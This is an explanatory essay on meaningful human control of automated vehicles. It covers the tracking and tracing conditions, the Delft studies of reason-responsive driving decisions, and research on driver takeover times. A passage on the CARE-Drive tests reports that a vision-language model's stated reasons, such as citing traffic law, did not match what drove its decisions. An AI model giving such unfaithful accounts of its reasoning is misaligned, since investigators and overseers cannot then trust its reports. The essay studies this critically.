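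The invented planner figures for the motorway example show how each half can fail. With equal weights, the car brakes in its lane, but it would swerve left if the motorcyclist were not there. Its behaviour therefore depends on the motorcyclist's presence, as it should. If the software puts the chance of hitting the motorcyclist much too low, the car swerves whether or not anyone is in the left lane, because it has the facts wrong. It also swerves in both cases if the manufacturer gives its customer a weight of 3. It then has the facts right but doesn't respond adequately to the reason against endangering the motorcyclist.

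Engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had lanes to itself. A low speed limit works similarly, because a car that can stop in time doesn't need to weigh one person's safety against another's.

### Tracing and the duty to check

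The second condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. Philosophers often explain it with a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

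Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. *Tracing* requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it, and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for how the system affects the world and for their own role in it.

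The same person must meet both parts. It is not enough for an engineer to meet (a) and a user to meet (b).

Their main example comes from aviation. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that coordinate with nearby aircraft and direct them away from each other. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is to defer to the system. The pilot can override it, and there are policies on when to do so, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding theirs.

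A pilot's responsibility begins before the flight. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that users have a duty to check, or have someone check for them, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check and later finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for the crash, even though they could do nothing about it at the time. But pilots can't inspect everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult.

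Before switching on a Level 3 system, an operator could ask similar questions, such as whether the car will let them steer out of the lane and what it will do if it can't stop in time. Pilots have training, manuals and company procedures to help them find out. A car owner can look up the system's speed limit and approved roads, but probably not how strongly the car resists the driver's steering in an emergency or how much weight its rules give to a motorcyclist's safety, because manufacturers publish so little. It would be unfair to blame operators for skipping a check they couldn't carry out, and by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasoning, the manufacturer is responsible for that failure.

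### The same crash with two operators

Suppose the car in the motorway example brakes in its lane, hits the stopped car at 41 km/h and injures the person inside. The planner detected the motorcyclist correctly and gave everyone equal weight, so it meets the tracking condition, at least for anyone who thinks equal weights are right.

In one version, the operator knows what the system can do, including that it stays in its lane when it can't swerve safely and that at 100 km/h it can't stop for something that appears 40 m ahead. They also know that others may hold them to account for using it. This operator satisfies both parts of the tracing condition. They could not have prevented the collision in the second and a half available, but they relied on the system knowingly, like the person who tosses the coin. That does not make them blameworthy, since accepting a small, well-understood risk may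 be as reasonable here as in ordinary driving.

In the other version, the operator believes that the car can stop for anything its sensors detect. The vehicle and the crash are the same, so tracking is unchanged, but the operator doesn't satisfy part (a). Tracing then depends on the manufacturer. If an engineer or manager knows about the 40 m problem and accepts that they will have to answer for such crashes, the tracing condition is met without the operator. If the engineers know about the problem but consider it the driver's responsibility, nobody meets both parts, which leaves a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military equivalent, in which programmers leave responsibility to commanders who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

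The phrase "in a position to understand" leaves open how much effort an ordinary buyer should make to learn the car's limits. If the manual explained the relevant limit clearly and the operator never opened it, the operator was arguably in a position to understand, and the crash may trace back to their neglect. If the advertising suggested that the car could handle anything, the operator probably wasn't in that position.

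Two identical crashes can differ in human control because of what somebody believed, which may seem odd. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, as well as identifying someone to blame afterwards. An engineer who knows about the 40 m problem and expects to answer for it has a reason to increase the following distance. An operator with the same knowledge might leave the system off in dense, fast traffic. Knowing about the problem would make a difference over many journeys, even if it made none on this one.

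### Reasons near to and far from the road

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied tracking to "dual-mode" vehicles, which either a human or the system can drive. They began with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides a driver's work into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). They found this model too lenient as an account of control, because a car could count as being under human control just because it followed someone's very general plan, through processes that the person neither understood nor influenced.

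They proposed a *proximity scale*, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. Moral values and social norms, including those behind traffic law, are at the far end. A person's strategic plans, such as driving home, come next, followed by tactical choices and then operational intentions, such as pressing the brake. The more distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through the nearer ones. Governments tend to hold reasons towards the far end, and drivers towards the near end. In a white paper, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, places a vehicle's settings, such as maximum speed and following distance, nearer to the operational end than the law is.

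The scale depends on the order of reasons, and a long delay does not change it. A person on Earth who steers a Mars rover away from a crater has an operational intention, even though the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive. An engineer's intention to brake might similarly take effect through an emergency rule several years later. The comparison is limited because the rover's driver has seen the crater, but the engineer has never seen this motorcyclist.

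Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to analyse dual-mode cars such as the Tesla Model S that drove into a crossing lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it responded to his operational intentions. But it failed to act on his intention to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was unable to step in, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more human intervention does not always give humans more control. A more capable system could have served the driver's purposes when he was unable to do so himself.

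Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a simple policy for conflicts between reasons. The vehicle ignores any near reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then responds to the nearest reason that remains. In one of their stories, John comes across a crash on his way home and tries to accelerate away. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue ranks above his wish to go home. They don't necessarily recommend such a car, and they regard the choice of policy as moral and political. Other policies could give drivers more freedom.

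In the motorway example, this policy would make the car resist an operator who steered left, because the intention to steer conflicts with the more distant reason not to hit a motorcyclist, which the operator presumably shares. Regulation 157 already permits something similar. But if the sensors have falsely detected the motorcyclist, the operator's reasons don't conflict, and the car resists only because of the sensor error.

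### Requirements for designers

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Meaningful human control* four properties that are more practical.

The first property is a *moral operational design domain*. Manufacturers already specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a system can work. They should also specify the situations in which it ought to work, given the relevant moral reasons. The second property is that the human and the system have compatible models of the task and of each other's abilities. This property is missing if the car is designed to rely on its operator to take over while the operator expects the car to cope.

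The third property concerns the match between what people answer for and what they can do. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

An operator warned 1.4 seconds before impact may have the authority to steer but has very little ability to use it, and should therefore bear little responsibility for the last second. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite a last-second alert as an example of a design that limits a driver's ability.

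The fourth property is an explicit link between the system's actions and humans who are aware of their responsibility. People should know what they are responsible for when they make a decision, and an investigator should later be able to trace a crash back to the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. With a trained network, an investigator could use records to identify who chose the simulated crashes and penalties, but might not be able to tell from them how those choices produced a particular swerve. Researchers have since tried to apply these ideas to vehicles' decisions, for example in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026).

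### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a vehicle to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, so a vehicle can be under meaningful human control without an operator. For example, a robotaxi with a sleeping passenger could be under such control if it responded to the right reasons and somebody at the company satisfied the tracing condition.

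Control can also serve bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They hold that this meets both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands what it is doing. They consider meaningful human control necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. A comparable carmaker would set its customer's weight to 3 on purpose, knowing what that meant for motorcyclists and accepting that it would have to answer for the results.

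This verdict is hard to reconcile with a condition that refers to the *relevant* moral reasons. For driving, the same two philosophers suggest that cars should follow all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not necessarily an individual driver's interpretation of them. The car with the weight of 3 probably fails the tracking condition if society's reasons are the relevant ones, but it passes if the relevant reasons are those of whoever deploys the system, as in the commander's case. The philosophers accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, so the account alone isn't enough to determine whether this car is under control.

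Veluwenkamp (2022) attributes part of the problem to the word "reason", which can mean two things. A *motivating* reason is the one a person acts on, usually a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. If the operator steers left because they believe the lane is empty, they have a motivating reason. The motorcyclist's presence is a normative reason against steering left, whether or not the operator has noticed the motorcyclist.

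He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the underlying theories of responsibility do. A drug addict responds to motivating reasons, such as the desire for a high, but lacks control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. A system that tracked people's actual intentions would therefore track the wrong reasons. This supports letting the car resist the operator's steering when the motorcyclist is really there. It also seems to reverse the conclusion about the unlawful attack, since the weapon ignores the strongest normative reasons against it. The commander would then be plainly responsible without having meaningful control, which is awkward for a theory that links the two.

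Veluwenkamp's second argument is that tracking may not show who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If so, the reason not to injure the motorcyclist applies equally to the operator, the engineer and the regulator, and the car's response to it can't show which of them is responsible. Defenders of the account could reject agent-neutral reasons, but many people accept moral theories that include them. Defenders could instead go back to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of the theories that made tracking plausible. Veluwenkamp prefers to say that tracking governs only how a system should behave, and that tracing alone determines who is responsible.

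This is probably the cleanest version of the account, and it deals with the case of the commander, to whom the attack clearly traces. Designers no longer have to ask whose wishes the car should follow, but they still have to decide which facts matter and how much. This version also reduces the role of people in human control, because a car that reliably did the right thing would satisfy the tracking condition regardless of what anyone wanted. Only the tracing condition would still connect the car to particular people.

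### Responding to reasons or being able to intervene

On a narrower view, humans have control only if they can step in and change what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a strict version to Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, who argue that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The narrower view fits the ordinary meaning of "control", since a train passenger who can't reach the brakes does not control the train. The ability to intervene is also easier to verify than responsiveness to moral reasons, because researchers can measure whether people manage to intervene in time.

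On the strict version, a fixed emergency rule is outside human control whenever it takes effect faster than the operator can respond. Emergency rules exist mainly for such moments, so improving the rule's content would not bring it under control. The manufacturer would have to give the operator more time through lower speeds, longer gaps or earlier warnings. A few seconds might be enough for someone who is ready. A fighter pilot may have only that long to decide whether to fire a missile, according to an article in Just Security. But the pilot is trained and already watching, while a Level 3 operator may be doing something else.

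Roff and Moyes take a middle position, requiring the capacity for timely intervention but allowing it to come from a human, another system or a process. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A program that checks the planner's path and can brake instead of following it would qualify, and so might a manufacturer that withdrew a bad rule after the first few crashes. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law insists that meaningful human control never meant direct physical control of a weapon and that "the loop" is an unhelpful idea. These looser versions are compatible with fixed emergency rules, although the intervention they describe would come from the manufacturer or its software.

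If control means responding to reasons, it depends on how much the rule takes into account, not on whether the rule is fixed. A car that followed the rule "always brake in lane" would hit a stopped car if it couldn't brake in time, even if the lanes on both sides were empty. The rule "brake in lane unless the next lane is clear" responds to more of the relevant facts, and a well-tested planner may respond to even more. The people who wrote the rule must also understand it and accept that they are responsible for it.

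The two views conflict on whether the operator's steering should always override the car's. If control means being able to intervene, it should, even during an emergency manoeuvre. If control means responding to reasons, the car should sometimes override the operator. The better design depends partly on whether the sensors are wrong more often than an operator who has just looked back at the road.

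Manufacturers could exploit either view. They could present a steering override as human control even though hardly anyone would use it in time. Or they could show that the car responds to good reasons and that their own engineers understand it, and conclude that it is under meaningful human control. That conclusion might be true, and it would close the responsibility gap. But the engineers would have the control, while the operator might still have a legal duty to take care and almost no means of doing so during the emergency.

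## Do vehicles' decisions answer to human reasons, and can that be tested?

Researchers can time an operator's intervention to see whether it came soon enough. Tracking, the condition that a vehicle responds to the relevant reasons and facts, is harder to measure because someone must first decide which reasons are relevant and what a good response would be. The most sustained attempt to measure tracking in cars comes from Delft University of Technology. Much of that work uses one everyday scenario, adapted from a video of a Tesla, in which an automated car is stuck behind a slow cyclist. The opposite lane is empty, but solid lines forbid crossing into it.

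### Which reasons should a car respond to?

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. All but one were from the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The researchers asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons:

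- safety, traffic law, efficiency and comfort
- fairness, social legitimacy, local driving customs and public acceptance
- environmental impact and interaction with other road users
- constant monitoring of the road, the driver's alertness and the handover of control.

Five of these categories each come from a single expert, so the list is better evidence of the range of reasons than of their importance.

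The experts then watched a video of the cyclist problem, in which the car's passenger had to get to a meeting on time. The questions were about what would happen next, but several experts also said what should happen. Only one, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Others wanted it to overtake, because following for a long time can disrupt traffic, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist uneasy.

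When reasons conflicted, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable, though efficiency and comfort also mattered. Obeying traffic law was the default, but many experts would let the car break a rule if this served other values and kept everyone safe. Suryana and colleagues inferred this order from the experts' explanations, not from a direct ranking.

The order does not determine what the car should do, because safety can be a reason either to stay behind or to overtake. Somebody still has to estimate and compare the risks. One expert expected the car to stay behind to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to overtake because holding up traffic also creates risks.

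The study also adopts Veluwenkamp's view that the relevant reasons are normative, meaning that they actually count in favour of an action. Interviews, however, can record only what people believe counts in favour of it. The cyclist's comfort, for example, would still have been a reason even if all 18 experts had forgotten it.

### Scoring a path against several people's reasons

Engineers have to turn such reasons into numbers to use them in software. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to feel safe and comfortable. Each person has a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, and the car looks for a new path if any score falls below 0.7.

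In a simulation, a car without this supervision followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car briefly used the opposite lane to overtake and arrived after 18 seconds. The supervision detects a problem, but the planner chooses the new path.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, added a method for comparing paths. It calculates each person's satisfaction at every time step, averages it over the path and combines the results:

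path score = B × Σ (person's weight × person's average satisfaction).

The weights add up to 1. The balance factor, B, is 1 if everyone has equal weight and 0 if anyone has none. Satisfaction stays at 1 until the car crosses a limit and then falls as e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit.

Suppose the car has been 6 m behind the cyclist for 12 seconds. In the supervision study, the driver tolerates 10 seconds of following within 12 m, so the driver's satisfaction is e^(−0.2 × 2) = 0.67. The cyclist tolerates 5 seconds within 8 m. The car is 2 m too close and has stayed 7 seconds too long, so the cyclist's satisfaction is e^(−0.2 × 2) × e^(−0.2 × 7) = 0.17. The policymaker's is 1, because the car is in its lane.

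The table uses invented positions and equal weights to compare two paths, averaging over three moments, at 12, 14 and 16 seconds. On the first path, the car stays 6 m behind the cyclist. On the second, it is beside the cyclist at 14 seconds, 2 m away and 1 m over the line, and by 16 seconds it is far ahead in its own lane.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
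| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Overtake | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.41 | **0.68** |

When Suryana and colleagues compared four simulated paths with equal weights, an overtaking path ranked first and staying behind ranked last. The top-ranked path passed closest to the cyclist, which is surprising for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. Averaging probably explains part of this result. In the worked example, the cyclist's satisfaction drops to 0.05 while the car is alongside, but a perfect score two seconds later more than offsets the drop.

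The result also depends on the constant 0.2, which the researchers used for both metres and seconds. One metre over the line therefore reduces the policymaker's satisfaction as much as one second of extra waiting reduces the driver's. With lanes 3.5 m wide, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane would still score 0.70 with the policymaker. In the worked example, if the other two people shared the remaining weight equally, the policymaker's weight would have to exceed about 0.81 for staying behind to score highest. The balance factor can't change which path scores highest, because it depends only on the weights and multiplies every path's score by the same amount.

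Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine the right weights. They also note that a police officer may regard crossing a line as illegal, however short the distance. They suggest that approval authorities could infer the priorities behind a car's chosen path without seeing the manufacturer's source code. This would be useful for emergency rules, but a wide range of priorities can explain a single choice. In the worked example, any policymaker's weight from just above 0 to 0.81 would explain the decision to overtake.

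### Changing the reasons and watching the decision

A vehicle's path can fit people's reasons by chance, so a high score does not show that those reasons helped produce the path. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of reasons in vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Developers are exploring these models as a way for cars to interpret traffic and recommend actions.

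The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-4.1, an already outdated OpenAI model. They gave it a simulated view of the cyclist and a description of the speeds and distances, and asked whether to overtake. In some runs, the instructions also included the thirteen kinds of reasons from the interviews, with avoiding physical harm always first. They ran each combination 30 times.

No model overtook without the reasons. With them, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the instructions also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest model never overtook in more than 11 runs.

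This is good evidence that the added text changed the decision. But the researchers always added all thirteen reasons together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. They also didn't test an equally long text that was irrelevant or favoured staying behind. The list may simply have worked as permission to break a traffic rule.

The researchers then kept the reasons in place and changed the facts, using the largest model and a scene with an oncoming car. They tested 120 combinations in 3,600 runs and fitted a statistical model to the results. Each row below changes one thing from the first row.

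| Situation | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is what tracking requires. The other responses are less reassuring. A longer wait did not significantly change the likelihood of overtaking, and a passenger in a hurry reduced it. The reduction may be sensible caution, but the researchers had expected an increase.

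The last row is the most worrying because the permitted length of an explanation is no reason to overtake or stay behind, yet limiting it cut the odds of overtaking more than sixtyfold. Moving the oncoming car from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds away raised the odds only about twentyfold. A system this sensitive to the format of its instructions does not reliably track reasons, even if it often makes the right decision.

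The measure of agreement with the experts is also doubtful. Suryana and colleagues chose their final set-up partly because it overtook in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. They counted this as agreeing with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane.

### Does a model act on the reasons it cites?

Earlier research found that language models' explanations can be rationalisations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In CARE-Drive, researchers checked 360 explanations from the largest model, and every one acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal. Yet the model overtook in anywhere from 0 to 29 of 30 runs, depending on the scene and the instructions. Its mention of the law therefore didn't show whether the law had affected the decision.

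A more informative test is to change a reason and see whether the decision changes too. An explanation that this model overtook because the passenger was in a hurry would be misleading, because mentioning the hurry made overtaking less likely overall. The same kind of test works for a neural network that gives no explanations. It can't show how a model uses a reason internally, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, but tracking is mainly about how behaviour would change if the reasons changed.

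After a crash, if the car's log contains the sentence "I braked to protect the motorcyclist", an investigator should treat it as a claim to test, for example by running the same scene without the motorcyclist.

### What the vehicle's behaviour leaves out

Suryana's dissertation combines the work on cyclists with studies of Tesla users and a driving-simulator study. It concludes that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking, but behaviour alone can't establish tracing, which depends on what the people involved understand. For example, only the operator's knowledge differed between the two versions of the motorway crash.

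The dissertation treats meaningful human control as a guiding principle that designers never finish applying. One of its accompanying propositions is that no one will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control." That is plausible, but awkward for regulators, who must either approve or refuse a car.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, pays more attention to the people around the system. The framework, intended for any autonomous system, divides the system into parts and links them to people and processes at different distances from its operation, as on the proximity scale. Calvert criticises a weapons framework for concentrating on the operator, because many other people can influence what a system does.

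Calvert also describes an earlier model for scoring tracing in vehicles, which estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score requires both data from the vehicle and evidence about people, such as what the operator had learned about the car and what the engineers knew.

Designers, regulators and others not directly involved in driving exert control mainly by updating the system. After the motorway crash, for example, the manufacturer could lengthen the following distance in every car it has sold. Drivers can improve their control through training and experience. Calvert assumes that a vehicle using AI will also learn to follow human reasons better, but this is doubtful because more training improves whatever the manufacturer rewards, which may not be what matters morally. Calvert built the framework from existing literature, so it organises the search for control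 but doesn't show that any particular car is under human control.

### From a cyclist to a two-second emergency

In the motorway example, a car travelling at 100 km/h with a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead hits it after about two seconds, even if it brakes fully at once. The models in CARE-Drive were too slow for this case. They needed about 4 to 6 seconds on average to give a decision with a short explanation, and 17 to 20 seconds with a full one. A smaller model running in the car might be faster, but it would need its own tests.

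The scoring formulas are also too slow. The driver's satisfaction starts to fall only after 10 seconds of following, then takes another 1.8 seconds to reach the threshold for a new plan. The formulas don't measure injury either. With the 8 m limit, a car touching the cyclist would still score 0.20 for clearance. This is tolerable in ordinary driving because the planner should already have excluded paths that lead to a collision. When every path may lead to a collision, the method would need estimates of harm like those in the Munich planner, and it should probably consider each person's worst moment instead of the average.

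The experts' ranking of safety above traffic law and efficiency also gives little guidance in the motorway example, because it doesn't specify whose safety comes first. Suryana and colleagues describe the standard crash tests for automated cars as ethically straightforward because avoiding a collision benefits everyone. That is true when the car can stop, but a swerve may protect one person by endangering another.

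Changing one fact at a time does carry over. Testers can run the motorway scene before the car goes on sale, so the two-second limit applies to the car and not to them. If they remove the motorcyclist, the car should become more willing to swerve left. If they only switch off the motorcyclist's headlight, the car's decision should stay the same. They would need many more than 30 runs, however, because a car that makes a dangerous choice 1 per cent of the time has about a 74 per cent chance of making none in 30 runs.

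Tests of everyday driving also matter because ordinary decisions create some emergencies. A car that overtakes a cyclist when another vehicle is approaching may soon have to choose between a head-on collision and cutting in on the cyclist. Testers could check whether the car overtakes in smaller gaps or follows more closely when a passenger is in a hurry, since both would leave it less time to react when something goes wrong.

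## Can the person in the car intervene in time?

In the motorway example, the operator almost certainly cannot intervene in time. The stopped car comes into view 40 m ahead, which leaves the operator 1.44 s if the automated car does nothing and about 2 s if it brakes at once. Few people who have been looking at a phone can find the danger, understand it and respond usefully in that time. But other emergencies leave far more time, and some failures can be caught only by a human.

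### Takeover time and takeover quality

*Takeover time* runs from the prompt to take over until the person starts driving. The prompt is usually the car's transition demand, though in some experiments it is the danger coming into view. Researchers disagree about when driving starts, and some measure to the moment the hands return to the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measure to the first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Hands return to the wheel at about the same speed in every situation, probably by reflex, so the first conscious input is a better sign of whether the driver has understood what is going on.

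*Takeover quality* is how well the person drives after taking over. It covers things like collisions, near misses, harsh braking and drifting out of the lane. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of it in the literature and no accepted standard. For example, some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

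Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either 5 or 7 seconds' warning before they would reach a hazard. Those given 5 seconds responded sooner (after 2.10 s on average, compared with 2.89 s) but drove worse. Liang and colleagues report that drivers under tight deadlines tend to overreact, which matters a great deal if a motorcyclist is in the next lane.

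### How long people take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to drive a simulator that sometimes drove itself. While it did, they either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then took over when prompted. Nothing dangerous was happening and they had no deadline. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control at a simulated 70 mph, according to *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* in the engineering magazine Eureka. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

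The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) stressed that designers should consider the range of takeover times, not only the average. That is good advice for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway. But the longest time, 25.7 seconds, doesn't show how slowly someone would react to a stationary car, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry.

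The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Their mean was 2.72 s, and they ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 s in urgent situations, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or participants had to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 s in situations with low urgency.

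Drivers take over more slowly partly because they have more time. Within individual studies, giving them a longer deadline added 1.35 s to their average takeover time. Takeover time therefore reflects both ability and motivation, and the relevant figure for the motorway example is the one measured under urgent deadlines.

Even that figure needs caution, because only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car and an average doesn't show how long the slowest people took, who are the most likely to crash. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), pointed out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that the analysis covered how long people took, not how well they drove.

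Drivers can respond faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is probably close to the best an attentive person can do and is little help in estimating how quickly an owner reading messages would respond.

The review also reports how much time experimenters recommend giving drivers, which ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they allow 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6.00 seconds for the driver to assess the situation and act, or 8.65 seconds in total. The ten seconds that Regulation 157 usually provides is therefore reasonable for a typical driver, though not necessarily for a slow one. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

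### What slows people down

Some of the studies in the meta-analysis changed one condition and kept the rest the same, so we can estimate how much time each condition adds. The table gives the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found and converts them into distance travelled at 100 km/h.

| Change | Effect on takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | 37 m |
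| Having eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s | 33 m |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s | 14 m |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | 8 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | 28 m |
| Audible warning instead of a visual one only* | −1.41 s | 39 m |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver's response far more than looking at a fixed screen does, perhaps because the driver has to put the phone down. Looking at a fixed screen can still be risky, because someone who looks up from it may brake almost as quickly as an attentive driver while knowing much less about the traffic on either side.

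The effect of practice suggests that experiments overestimate how well real operators take over. Participants know that they are in a takeover study and often face several takeovers within an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go for months without one.

The effect of long, uneventful driving is harder to measure in seconds. Zhang and colleagues left out the duration of automated driving because many papers didn't record it. According to Liang and colleagues, prolonged monitoring and boredom cause mental fatigue, which can turn into drowsiness and slow a person's movements. An experiment with ten minutes of automated driving may miss most of this fatigue.

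Much of the harm from misplaced trust probably occurs before the emergency, when people come to believe they can safely look away. Investigators of the fatal Jiangxi crash, for example, named over-reliance on the driver assistance as a main cause. Trust is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, where participants are new to the system and expect it to fail.

### The motorway example against the clock

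The next table applies the takeover times to the motorway example, assuming that the automated car does nothing until the operator responds and that the operator then brakes fully at 8 m/s².

| Who responds | Time to respond | Distance covered first | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car, at once | 0 s | 0 m | 41 km/h |
| Fastest group average in the meta-analysis | 0.69 s | 19 m | 75 km/h |
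| Average in the manufacturers' data | 1.14 s | 32 m | 91 km/h |
| Average in urgent experiments | 2.25 s | 63 m | 100 km/h |
| Average in all experiments | 2.72 s | 76 m | 100 km/h |
| Slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 s | 714 m | 100 km/h |

In the last three rows, the car reaches the obstacle before the operator acts. Even if the car were braking by itself, the collision would come after about 2.0 s, too soon for an operator with an average urgent takeover time.

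In the motorway example, some drivers would touch the controls before the crash, but mostly too late to achieve much. Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, found that drivers watching a video took 2.23 s on average to respond to an audible warning, with a standard deviation of 1.27 s. If their times followed a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, about three in ten responded within 1.44 s, the time before the crash. Steering around the stopped car takes roughly 0.9 s, so a driver would have to start within about 0.5 s, which is faster than any group average in the meta-analysis.

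The experiments also test less urgent emergencies than this one. A common set-up gives distracted drivers 7 seconds to intervene, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 194 m. The shortest deadline in the review's table is 2 seconds, from an experiment at 72 km/h that led to a recommendation of 5 seconds.

If a transition demand gives ten seconds' notice, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 m in that time. That much notice is feasible when the system can detect in advance that it won't be able to continue, for example when the car is approaching roadworks or the end of its approved stretch of motorway. Most people will manage the takeover in these cases, and the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if they don't.

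The in-vehicle operator's role is less clear when the obstacle is a stationary car. If the automated car detects the obstacle 278 m away, it can stop without help by braking gently, at about 1.4 m/s². If it first detects the obstacle at 40 m, it has to act alone. If it never detects the obstacle, it issues no transition demand. The operator could make the biggest difference in this last case, but only if they happen to be watching the road.

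### When the car gives no warning

Engineers call this kind of undetected error a *silent failure*. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers cope with one. They asked whether drivers cope better when they and the car steer together, and whether drivers who feel in control actually are.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles approached. In each automated run, the car failed to detect one of the motorcyclists, steered towards that rider and would hit them unless the driver intervened. The drivers knew the system was unreliable and that they had to step in if it behaved unsafely. They had no pedals, so they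 could only steer.

Each driver completed four runs with each of two designs. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the car follows the combined force. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough and gradually took over again after the driver had let go for more than a second.

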